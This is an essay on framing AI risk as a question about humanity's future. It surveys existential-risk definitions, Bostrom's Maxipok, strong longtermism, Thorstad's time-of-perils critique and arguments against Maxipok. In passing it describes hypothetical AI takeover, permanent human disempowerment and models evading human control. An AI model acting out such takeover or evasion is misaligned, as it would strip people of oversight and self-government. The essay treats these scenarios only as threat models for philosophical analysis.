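# AI risk as a question about the future of humanity: arguments, evidence and effects on governance priorities

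## What it means to treat AI risk as a question about humanity's future

The harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause differ enormously in size and in how soon they might come. They range from harms already happening, such as fraud with cloned voices and software that screens out job applicants unfairly, to ones that may never happen, the most extreme being the death of everyone alive. Some philosophers, researchers and company heads think the largest possible harms make advanced AI a question about whether humanity survives and what its long-run future will be like. Critics reply that discussing AI in these terms distorts public debate and diverts effort from people AI is hurting now. The two sides disagree about facts, values and framing, which is the choice of which features of an issue to put first. That choice affects which questions and remedies seem to follow.

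Suppose a national AI regulator has just received money for ten new inspectors. An official who favours the present-harms framing is concerned with injuries to people now, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and harm to children. She would send the inspectors to employers, lenders and the makers of chatbots popular with teenagers to audit products already on sale. A colleague who favours the national-security framing is concerned with one state's safety and its position against rivals. He would have the inspectors trace where advanced chips end up and check whether a foreign intelligence service could steal domestic firms' models.

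Under the extinction framing, which gives priority to preventing humanity's death or permanent disempowerment, all ten inspectors would go to the handful of companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They would test whether the models evade human control or could help someone build a pathogen. The long-run framing covers humanity's whole future, including generations not yet born. It includes the concerns of the extinction framing, so most of its inspectors would go to the same companies, but one or two might examine something else, such as whether a president or the head of a company could use AI to seize power and keep it permanently.

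These plans overlap. An inspector who checks how well a company guards its models against theft helps with three of the four. But ten inspectors can't carry out all four plans in full, and the way AI risk is framed largely determines which work they drop.

### The terms

The central term is existential risk, and later writers mostly start from the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope, which is personal, local or global, and by intensity, which is endurable or terminal. Victims of an endurable harm can recover or cope, while victims of a terminal one die or permanently lose the chance to live the sort of life they wanted. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that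 began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom treated probability as a separate dimension, so a very unlikely risk can still be existential. He counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people feared at the time that it would set the atmosphere alight, although physicists now know that it could not have.

Catastrophic risk is less severe than existential risk. It is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. Laws often define such harm by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

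Extinction is hard to define. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first considers defining it as the disappearance of the human species and finds two problems. Humanity will end eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only an early end should count as a catastrophe. And if humans evolved into another species, or other intelligent and sentient beings replaced them, that would not necessarily be bad from an impartial point of view. She therefore arrives at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still excludes cases that analysts fear about as much, such as survivors of a nuclear war never rebuilding an advanced civilisation. One broader definition that she thinks reasonable covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Another uses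 expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, states that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe.

Humanity's future can also be long and disappointing. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents humanity's course as a curve v(t), the value at each moment t. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve from now on, V = ∫ v(t) dt, and the value of an action is how much it changes that area. Extinction brings the curve to zero early, whereas a trajectory change raises or lowers it for a very long time while humanity survives. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines a trajectory change as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term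 future. Beckstead, a philosopher who worked on the idea at Oxford, applies the term to small changes as well as drastic ones, provided they are important. He adds that the value of these changes need not depend on how many people will live, which matters to anyone who sees nothing good in adding people to the world but wants those who do live to live well.

Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or a distribution of power become so fixed that later generations can hardly change them. The effects of most government decisions fade within decades, so lock-in is the main reason to think that a decision made this century could still matter in the year 5000.

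These concepts usually go with longtermism, the moral view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The strong version makes it the overriding one. *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Thornley's outline of a paper by Greaves and William MacAskill, divides the strong version into an axiological form, about the value of actions, and a deontic form, about what people ought to do. Someone can accept that the far future holds most of the value at stake but deny that anyone has a duty to spend their life improving it.

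### Five cases

The simplest case to classify is the death of every human being this century, with no successors of any kind. It would be both human extinction and, on Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe.

People might live on, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems make every decision that matters and nobody can reverse those decisions. This is permanent disempowerment without extinction, and it is also a lock-in. Bostrom's definition covers it if the loss of potential is drastic. One of his scenarios is close to it, in which a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field) takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) groups permanent disempowerment with extinction as a failure to survive. People will still disagree about how much has been lost. For Greaves,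 who reasons impartially, much depends on whether the machines are sentient themselves or go on to create other beings whose lives go well. Neither outcome will make up for the loss to someone who cares about human self-government in particular.

An attack with an AI-designed pathogen that killed five thousand people would be a catastrophe, but far from an existential one. Bostrom makes the same distinction using a much larger disaster, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which could destroy whole cities but would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. The pathogen attack would count as a threat to humanity's long-run future only through its consequences, for example if it set off a world war.

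A lasting dictatorship is hard to classify because the answer depends on how long it lasts and how far it reaches. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that ended after ten years as a global endurable risk, though it would be horrible. A repressive world government stable enough never to fall is existential, and he thought that a small group in control of the first superintelligence might set one up. Nobody can tell the two apart at the start. Greaves imagines an observer just after an AI-assisted takeover of the world that looks permanent. If only permanence makes it an existential catastrophe, the observer cannot know that one has occurred. She can know that the risk was high, which is the useful information for a regulator. A dictatorship over one country is local in scope however long it lasts, even though it is terminal for many of its subjects.

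A biased hiring system is a present harm and falls under none of the larger terms. It could become part of a trajectory change if most employers bought the same system and later generations could not undo its standards, but that would take many further steps. It might also lead to disaster in a way nobody could foresee. Greaves addresses this kind of worry with the example of helping somebody across the road. Helping could change which people are later born and so bring about a tyranny a century later, but not helping is just as likely to do so. Such unforeseeable effects give an inspector no reason either to audit the hiring system or to leave it alone. The case for auditing it rests on the harm to the applicants it unfairly rejects.

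*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's typology excludes genocide from existential risk by definition, because a genocide destroys one people and leaves the rest of humanity standing. This describes the typology correctly. Bostrom does warn that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and classifying a disaster by size does not by itself determine what anyone should work on. But he also writes that the worst disasters so far, including the world wars, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Here he is judging how much these disasters matter as well as classifying them, and a reader can use his categories without accepting that judgment.

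### Where the ideas came from

Scientists and philosophers were writing about human extinction long before AI was a serious candidate for causing it. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned in 1955 that nuclear weapons might end the species. Bostrom's 2002 paper turned such worries into an academic subject and listed machine intelligence among the risks, alongside nuclear war and engineered viruses. His subjective opinion was that it would be a mistake to put the chance of some existential disaster below 25%. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Oxford institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement, recommended granting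 the institute up to about £13.4 million.

Two books brought the ideas to a wider public. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a researcher at the institute, estimated the probability of several existential risks and argued that humanity should start by spending more on protecting its future than it spends on ice cream. MacAskill, who had coined the word "longtermism" with Ord around 2017, published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. He paid more attention to values that might last, and used the abolition of slavery as an example of a moral change that need not have happened. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, critics within the field, had already described its dominant approach as techno-utopian in 2021 and asked for more varied and more democratic approaches.

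Concern about humanity's future moved quickly into AI policy after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government brought ministers and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier models. Politicians were already using the vocabulary of Bostrom's institute when Oxford closed it in April 2024.

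### Four separate claims

The politicians took up four claims together: one moral, one factual, one rhetorical and one institutional. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and support for one is easy to mistake for support for the others.

The moral claim is that future people's interests carry great weight. Its defenders argue that if suffering counts no less for happening far away, it should count no less for happening later. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies that common-sense morality lets people favour those more closely related to them, and that each later generation is less closely related to us. Greaves points out that someone may care a great deal about how future lives go and still doubt that extinction would be so bad. How bad it would be depends largely on whether it is good to bring happy people into existence, how suffering weighs against happiness, and what humans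 do to other animals. She thinks such a doubter would probably still consider a permanent, technologically enabled tyranny a catastrophe.

The factual claim, which moral argument can't settle, is that AI could alter the long-run future, and soon. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several ways this could happen, including a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). Its author thinks it fairly likely that such mechanisms will appear within a lifetime, but is "not very confident" that the events will occur.

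The evidence as of autumn 2026 leaves room for very different views on how soon human-level AI might arrive. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up on a test that people solve completely. No frontier model had reached 1% when the test came out in March. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction, and set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. But *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) reports that Le Cun, a pioneer of the field, does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives 2050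 as the median expert date for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. These views differ partly because people are forecasting different things.

The rhetorical claim is that talking about humanity's future improves public debate by getting people to take AI seriously and act. Critics hold the distraction hypothesis, that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. Both claims are about how audiences respond to the message, so researchers can test them by experiment. These experiments can't establish whether a warning is true, because people may act on a false warning or be put off by a true one.

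According to the institutional claim, budgets and laws should follow from the stakes. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which people should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, goes directly from the stakes to a ranking of work. A regulator also needs something its inspectors can measure, the power to compel a remedy, and a way to tell afterwards whether the work did any good.

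A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. A climate economist may give people in the year 2500 the same weight as her neighbours but think AI is an ordinary technology whose effects will fade long before then. An engineer at an AI company may believe that systems like his could determine who holds power for centuries, but not say so in public because he expects people to dismiss it as science fiction or marketing. A campaigner may find that talk of humanity's future draws large audiences, but still advise the regulator to send all its inspectors to employers and lenders, where they know what to look for and can get problems fixed this year. Someone can also support policies to reduce catastrophic risk without being concerned about the distant future. A minister with no interest in the year 2500 may fund tests of frontier models because a disaster during his term would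 kill his constituents.

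## Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk first

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should come before almost every other way of helping humanity, which goes much further than a minister's concern for his constituents. People who move from the moral claim about future generations to the institutional claim about budgets rely mainly on this argument. The conclusion depends heavily on what happens to the level of risk after this century, though the numbers involved are so large that it can seem impossible to resist.

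### Speed, safety and Maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could sustain ten billion people. On those figures, humanity loses over ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. If future minds ran on computers, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century. Bostrom converts this to roughly 10²⁹ a second, although dividing by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸. He says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

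Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though faster development could bring space settlement sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could delay settlement by decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years. A utilitarian, who wants total wellbeing to be as large as possible, should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk that humanity never settles space by one percentage point. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay in building superintelligence would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

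The argument took its standard form ten years later, when Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), applied it to public priorities. It comes down to five premises:

1. Human lives usually have significant positive value, and two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. The value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it, or on whether that person already exists.
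3. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, the number of future lives could be enormous.
4. People alive now can make such a catastrophe less likely, if only slightly.
5. People who want to benefit humanity as a whole should compare actions by their expected value.

Bostrom presents the first two premises as simplifying assumptions. He had argued in 2003 that weaker versions would be enough, as long as some significant part of what is good adds up across people. To show why the second premise matters, he uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because only the second ends a civilisation that may have nearly all of its history ahead. Someone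 who counts only people already alive will see the last 1% of deaths as a small addition to the other 99%.

For the third premise, Bostrom uses a modest estimate of the number of future lives that leaves out space travel and digital minds. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives, or a hundred million. This figure is an average, because the cut has a one in a hundred million chance of saving all 10¹⁶ lives and otherwise makes no difference.

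Bostrom mistakenly understates his larger figure by a factor of ten billion. He estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if most minds ran on computers, and gives this estimate a 1% chance of being correct. He then considers reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, but Bostrom describes it as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. The error does not affect his conclusion, which is a reason to be uneasy about the method. With numbers this large, nothing anyone could measure about a competing project would change the ranking.

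Maxipok follows from these calculations. Bostrom offers it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so following maximin would mean planning only for a world about to end. Maxipok instead directs effort to reducing the probability of existential catastrophe. It treats every outcome short of such a catastrophe as "OK". MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule because these outcomes can differ enormously in value.

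### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most careful version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. They compare the best available ways of helping people over roughly the next hundred years with the best ways of helping everyone after that. Their benchmark for the near future is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they use three estimates of the expected number of lives: 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" 10¹⁴. The last assumes ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts.

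Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection that the effects of anything done today will fade by arguing that some states of the world, once reached, tend to continue. Human extinction and humanity's continued existence are two examples. Rule by a superintelligence, whether it pursued its own goals or those of the dictator who built it, could be a third, because software can copy itself and does not age. An action that raises the chance of reaching a better state of this kind instead of a worse one will therefore have lasting effects.

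They then assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century at least as bad as extinction, and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would remove 1% of that risk. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Each $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one.

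On the restricted estimate, the argument depends almost entirely on AI. Further work to detect asteroids would save only 0.00003 lives per $100, and spending on pandemics would save 0.02, slightly fewer than bednets. Yet Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety. Their 0.1% estimate of the risk is deliberately cautious, since surveys from 2008 and 2018 both gave medians of 5%. But their claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is their own judgment, and the result is directly proportional to that 1%.

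The argument so far concerns which actions have the best results. To reach a claim about what people ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add the premise that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. The premise therefore does not justify atrocities for the sake of the future. Karri Heikkinen argues that it conflicts with many moral views on which small benefits to a great many people cannot add up to outweigh a large loss to a few. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such views would also excuse people from voting or cutting their carbon emissions, where the benefit to any one person is tiny. They concede that, unlike in their own case, voting does not require leaving identified people to die.

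### What if the danger never passes?

Defenders of the argument often stress that existential risk is high. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, though these estimates relied on subjective judgment. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk usually weakens the case for reducing it, even though it seems to strengthen that case.

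His reasoning uses a simple model developed by Ord and Tom Adamczewski. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction in each century (r) is 20%, the expected value of the future is four times the value of one century (4v). This is far less than the value of a billion years of civilisation, because humanity would probably die out within a few centuries.

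Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave every later century's risk unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, a total of v/r. Multiplying the two gives a gain of f × v. The r cancels because, when the risk is higher, the same proportional cut prevents more catastrophes but the future that each success saves is shorter in exact proportion. Cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only v.

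A gain of 0.1v is still large, equal to a billion lives if each century has ten billion. But it no longer increases with the number of people who could live over the next billion years, as Bostrom's figures do. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable strengthens the argument somewhat. If their values rose as v, 2v, 3v and so on, the same cut in risk would gain 0.5v, and if they rose as v, 4v, 9v and so on, it would gain 4.5v.

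The gain is much larger if the risk falls after this century. Suppose it drops from 20% to 0.01% a century and stays there. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v. The 10% cut still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it gains 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v, two thousand times as much as before. This assumes that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. In the same model, both "soon" and "very low" matter.

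| What happens to the 20% risk | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| It never falls | 0.1v |
| It falls to 1% a century after this century | 2v |
| It falls to 0.01% after this century | 200v |
| It falls to 0.01% after ten centuries at 20% | about 27v |
| It falls to 0.01% after twenty centuries at 20% | about 3v |

Bostrom's modest figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on an assumption of this kind. Thorstad quotes the figure in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* as he introduces an objection about cumulative risk. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach all 10¹⁶ lives, so preventing extinction this century saves that many only if nothing else destroys humanity in the following 9,999,999 centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, the average risk would have to be below about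 two in a million per century.

Defenders can reply that nobody should be confident that risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes this reply, citing Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. The critique adds that even a constant risk could be much lower than the commonly used 0.1% a year. The point about uncertainty is a good one. Someone who gives the time of perils in its strongest form a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should value the cut at about 20v, which is still two hundred times the constant-risk figure. But the ranking remains uncertain, because the value now depends on a probability that people have to estimate by judgment.

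### Would AI end the time of perils?

Thorstad (2022) maintains that arguments for a time of perils that do not appeal to AI are too weak to support the hypothesis in the form Bostrom's argument needs. If he is right, AI matters both as a source of the present danger and as the best hope of ending it.

Bostrom gives several reasons why existential risk might fall once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, when its abilities are close to the maximum feasible. It would have superintelligent advisers to help it foresee dangers. It would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and a disaster on one planet could not kill people living in self-sufficient colonies elsewhere. It might also have solved the global coordination problems that now make arms races hard to stop. Advanced AI could plausibly speed up all of these developments.

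AI could also prolong the danger. Riley Harris points out in a summary of Thorstad that space colonies are good protection against an asteroid but are unlikely to help much against an AI with the wrong goals, because it could follow people there. Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that lets almost anybody cause enormous harm, with no defence against it. If AI speeds up research, people would draw the balls faster, and nobody knows whether defences would keep up. Bostrom also describes futures in which humanity splits into competing factions after reaching maturity, or in which competition among machine intelligences gradually destroys what was good about humanity's early success.

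The optimistic view faces a further difficulty, because keeping risk at 0.01% a century for thousands of centuries requires an extraordinarily stable order. Greaves and MacAskill describe how AI could produce one, with a ruler whose police and army never rebel and whose successor is a machine that shares his goals. That society might face very little risk of extinction, but its stability would come from lock-in. People who rely on AI to end the time of perils therefore need a reason to think the order replacing it would be good as well as safe. Bostrom's reasons make some fall in risk believable, but none comes close to establishing a particular figure such as 0.01%.

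### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Even if the future is vast, many people doubt that they should act on a minute chance of affecting it. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles once the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

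Their theoretical reply draws on work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It starts with a large, guaranteed benefit and changes it in a long series of steps, each of which makes the benefit slightly less likely but much larger. Each step looks like an improvement. But if every one is, the final gamble, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, must be better than the original guarantee. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject some step, and so refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the benefit because of an arbitrarily small loss of probability. The argument shows that everyone has to accept something strange about extreme cases, which is a serious problem for critics but doesn't make fanaticism attractive.

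The practical reply is stronger. People wear helmets and seat belts against risks of about one in a million, which is the chance of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride or a 500-mile drive. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI spending changes the risk by one in 100,000, which is ten times higher. The reply is weaker for individuals, because a donor who gives $10,000 on the same terms changes the risk by one in ten billion, and people make hardly any ordinary decisions based on odds that small. The reply also doesn't cover Bostrom's figure of 10⁻²⁰, but defenders of government spending on AI safety can give up that calculation without weakening their case much.

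### Ignorance of long-run effects

Critics of longtermism also argue that nobody has any idea what today's actions will do over thousands of years, a problem that philosophers call cluelessness. In simple cases, such as Greaves's example of helping someone across the road, the unforeseeable effects cancel out. The problem is harder when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no reliable way to weigh them against each other.

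Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. Nobody then could have known that advancing science might be the most valuable thing to do for the future. These longtermists might instead have sincerely tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today could be missing something equally important.

The reply is that a decision can be reasonable even if better information would later change it, and that AI safety work is at least intended to reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that such work is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer. If a government knows too little to act, it can fund research or save the money until a better opportunity appears. This answers the general worry, but particular policies need their own defence. Bostrom warns that leaders could use speculative risks to justify aggression or an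 oppressive security bureaucracy, and that poor attempts at foresight could easily increase existential risk overall. For example, a government warned about superintelligence might regulate it, or might try to build it before a rival does.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider the view that it is wrong to settle on one exact probability and better to use a range. If the range for a policy includes some chance that it does no good, or does harm, the policy may be neither better nor worse than bednets. They don't believe any reasonable range includes numbers low enough to defeat the case for AI safety, but they are less sure of this than of their claim about exact probabilities.

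### People who may never exist

The objection with the most support in everyday morality is to the second premise. Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but see no comparable reason to create more happy people. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. Some philosophers hold that people ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no duty to create good ones, a position Teruji Thomas calls the Asymmetry. On views of this kind, the 10¹⁶ lives that extinction would prevent do not count towards how bad it would be.

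In 2003, Bostrom worked out what follows for a person-affecting utilitarian. If no one alive will benefit from the settlement of space, sudden extinction would deprive each person of about forty years of life. He considered this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not dominate everything else. If people now alive have even a 1% chance of living to enjoy very advanced technology, however, such a utilitarian would have to balance safety against speed, because those who die of old age before it arrives miss the benefits. The case for delaying AI is therefore much weaker than it is for a total utilitarian.

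Greaves and MacAskill's best reply is to switch to examples in which a very large population may still exist afterwards, such as a superintelligence taking over or a dictator using one to keep power for good. What matters then is how well those lives go, and Beckstead pointed out that this need not depend on any view about adding people. Southan (2022) says this reply relies on improving the average wellbeing of future people. The reply works for a lasting tyranny over human beings. For a takeover that kills everyone, it works only if the machines that come afterwards are conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be. The reply also gives up part of Bostrom's conclusion, because survival itself is no longer the priority.

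People can also have reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on the number of future lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom also suggests that each generation may be a custodian of what it inherited. A third reason is that humanity may not yet know what is most worth having, and must survive to find out. These reasons will persuade many people who are unmoved by the calculations. But a government can't use them to decide how many bednets to give up, because they don't establish how much reducing extinction risk is worth relative to other goods.

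### If AI risk is several per cent

Much of the argument about tiny probabilities becomes irrelevant if the risk from AI is far from tiny. Greaves and MacAskill cite two surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 5%, and they estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On those figures, spending $1 billion would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is high enough that acting on it doesn't require fanaticism.

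The spending also looks worthwhile without a time of perils. Take the least favourable version of Thorstad's model, in which total risk stays at 20% a century for ever, of which AI accounts for five points this century. Surviving this century is worth 5v, or fifty billion lives at ten billion a century. A reduction of one in 2,000 is then worth 25 million lives, at $40 each, compared with $4,000 for bednets. Most of those lives belong to the next few centuries, and none of the calculation relies on space settlement or a billion years on Earth. (A cost-benefit argument limited to people now alive leaves out future lives altogether.)

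If future lives are not counted, existential risk no longer beats every other cause by an overwhelming margin. A hundredfold advantage is large, but it depends on the guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. If the true figure were 0.01%, AI safety would only equal bednets, so the ranking depends on how effective the safety work is. If 10²⁴ future lives were counted, an error of that size would not change the ranking.

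A higher risk does not resolve the worry about cluelessness, because greater danger from AI raises both the good a successful policy does and the harm done by one that backfires. The moral objections are somewhat weaker when a 5% chance of catastrophe threatens people who already exist, but they still count against treating the loss as astronomical.

A strong case for some spending does not justify unlimited spending, either. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about a more expansive form. Greaves and MacAskill had already said that their argument depends on how little the world spends on the long-term future. They were not sure it would hold if the best work on that future already received a tenth of the world's income. The argument could therefore justify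 sending a regulator's first inspector to a company that trains frontier models, but not a tenth inspector.

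## The case for improving the long-run future as well as securing survival

Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, treats every future that avoids existential catastrophe as good enough. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, that even if we accept that the distant future matters most, following the rule could make the future worse. They imagine that small terrorist groups can build a biological weapon that would kill everyone. States could cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government, but that government would be more authoritarian and leave less room for different cultures and moral views. These changes would be permanent and make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later moment.

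Let the future be worth 1 if humanity survives without a world government. Its expected value is then 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so forming the government is a mistake. MacAskill and Assadi use a formula to separate the two effects. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money they could have used. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it:

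change in expected value = [P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)]

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part existential impact, which here is a gain of 0.01. The second part, trajectory impact, is a loss of 0.05. Anyone who follows Maxipok considers only the gain and so supports the world government. With a 5% loss of value, the world government would be worth forming only if it reduced extinction risk by more than five percentage points. MacAskill and Assadi made up the 5% figure, so the example shows that the rule can fail, but not how often it does.

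### Futures between worthless and perfect

Maxipok would still be a sound rule if the future were almost certain to be either nearly worthless or very good, and nobody could bring about anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, people can usefully change only the chance of a very good future. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if likely futures vary continuously in how good they are.

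One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that civilisations might improve themselves. Bostrom suggested that many civilisations that are good enough would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might learn what is morally best and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind. A defender can answer that once people own more than they could ever enjoy, they will spend the rest on their moral aims, however weak those are. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People can also have mistaken moral aims. A rich religious believer, for example, might spend everything on temples.

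MacAskill and Assadi summarised the paper in a forum post, *Against Maxipok*, where one commenter defended convergence. The commenter argued that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right would pool their evidence, and their moral views would grow more alike. The commenter accepted that this would not work for people with fixed causes, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows.

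There might also be a limit to how good a future can be. If no future could be much better than one where a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth, most civilisations that survive might come close to the maximum. MacAskill and Assadi share the intuition behind this view, but they think it fails once bad futures are considered. A hellish future with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so badness has no matching limit. They estimate that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If the limit on goodness is low, even a one in 10²² chance that somebody fills all of them with suffering would make human survival bad in expectation. People who held this view might have reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what Bostrom wants.

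The hardest argument to assess is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than nearly every other likely use. If so, any future that missed it would be almost worthless by comparison. The evidence comes from human experience and is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right, since we can infer little from either finding about minds that don't exist yet.

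Their best argument against Dichotomy is that different groups could divide up the future. If one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, and the people who favour it control 30% of the settled galaxy, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum, and any other share is possible. But the commenter who defended convergence pointed out that if there were a vast number of separate territories, their differences would average out, and nobody today could do much to change the total. The argument therefore works only if there are fairly few powerful groups.

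Several replies to *Against Maxipok* object that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, which MacAskill and Assadi turn into a strict claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. A few exceptions are enough to refute the strict claim, but replacing a rule of thumb requires a better one that people can follow. One reply also offers a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would leave it less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes, so followers of Maxipok would try to prevent them anyway. If this is correct, the two sides' disagreement about something like a permanent world dictatorship is mostly about labels, but they still disagree about moderate, lasting losses like the one in the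 world government example.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

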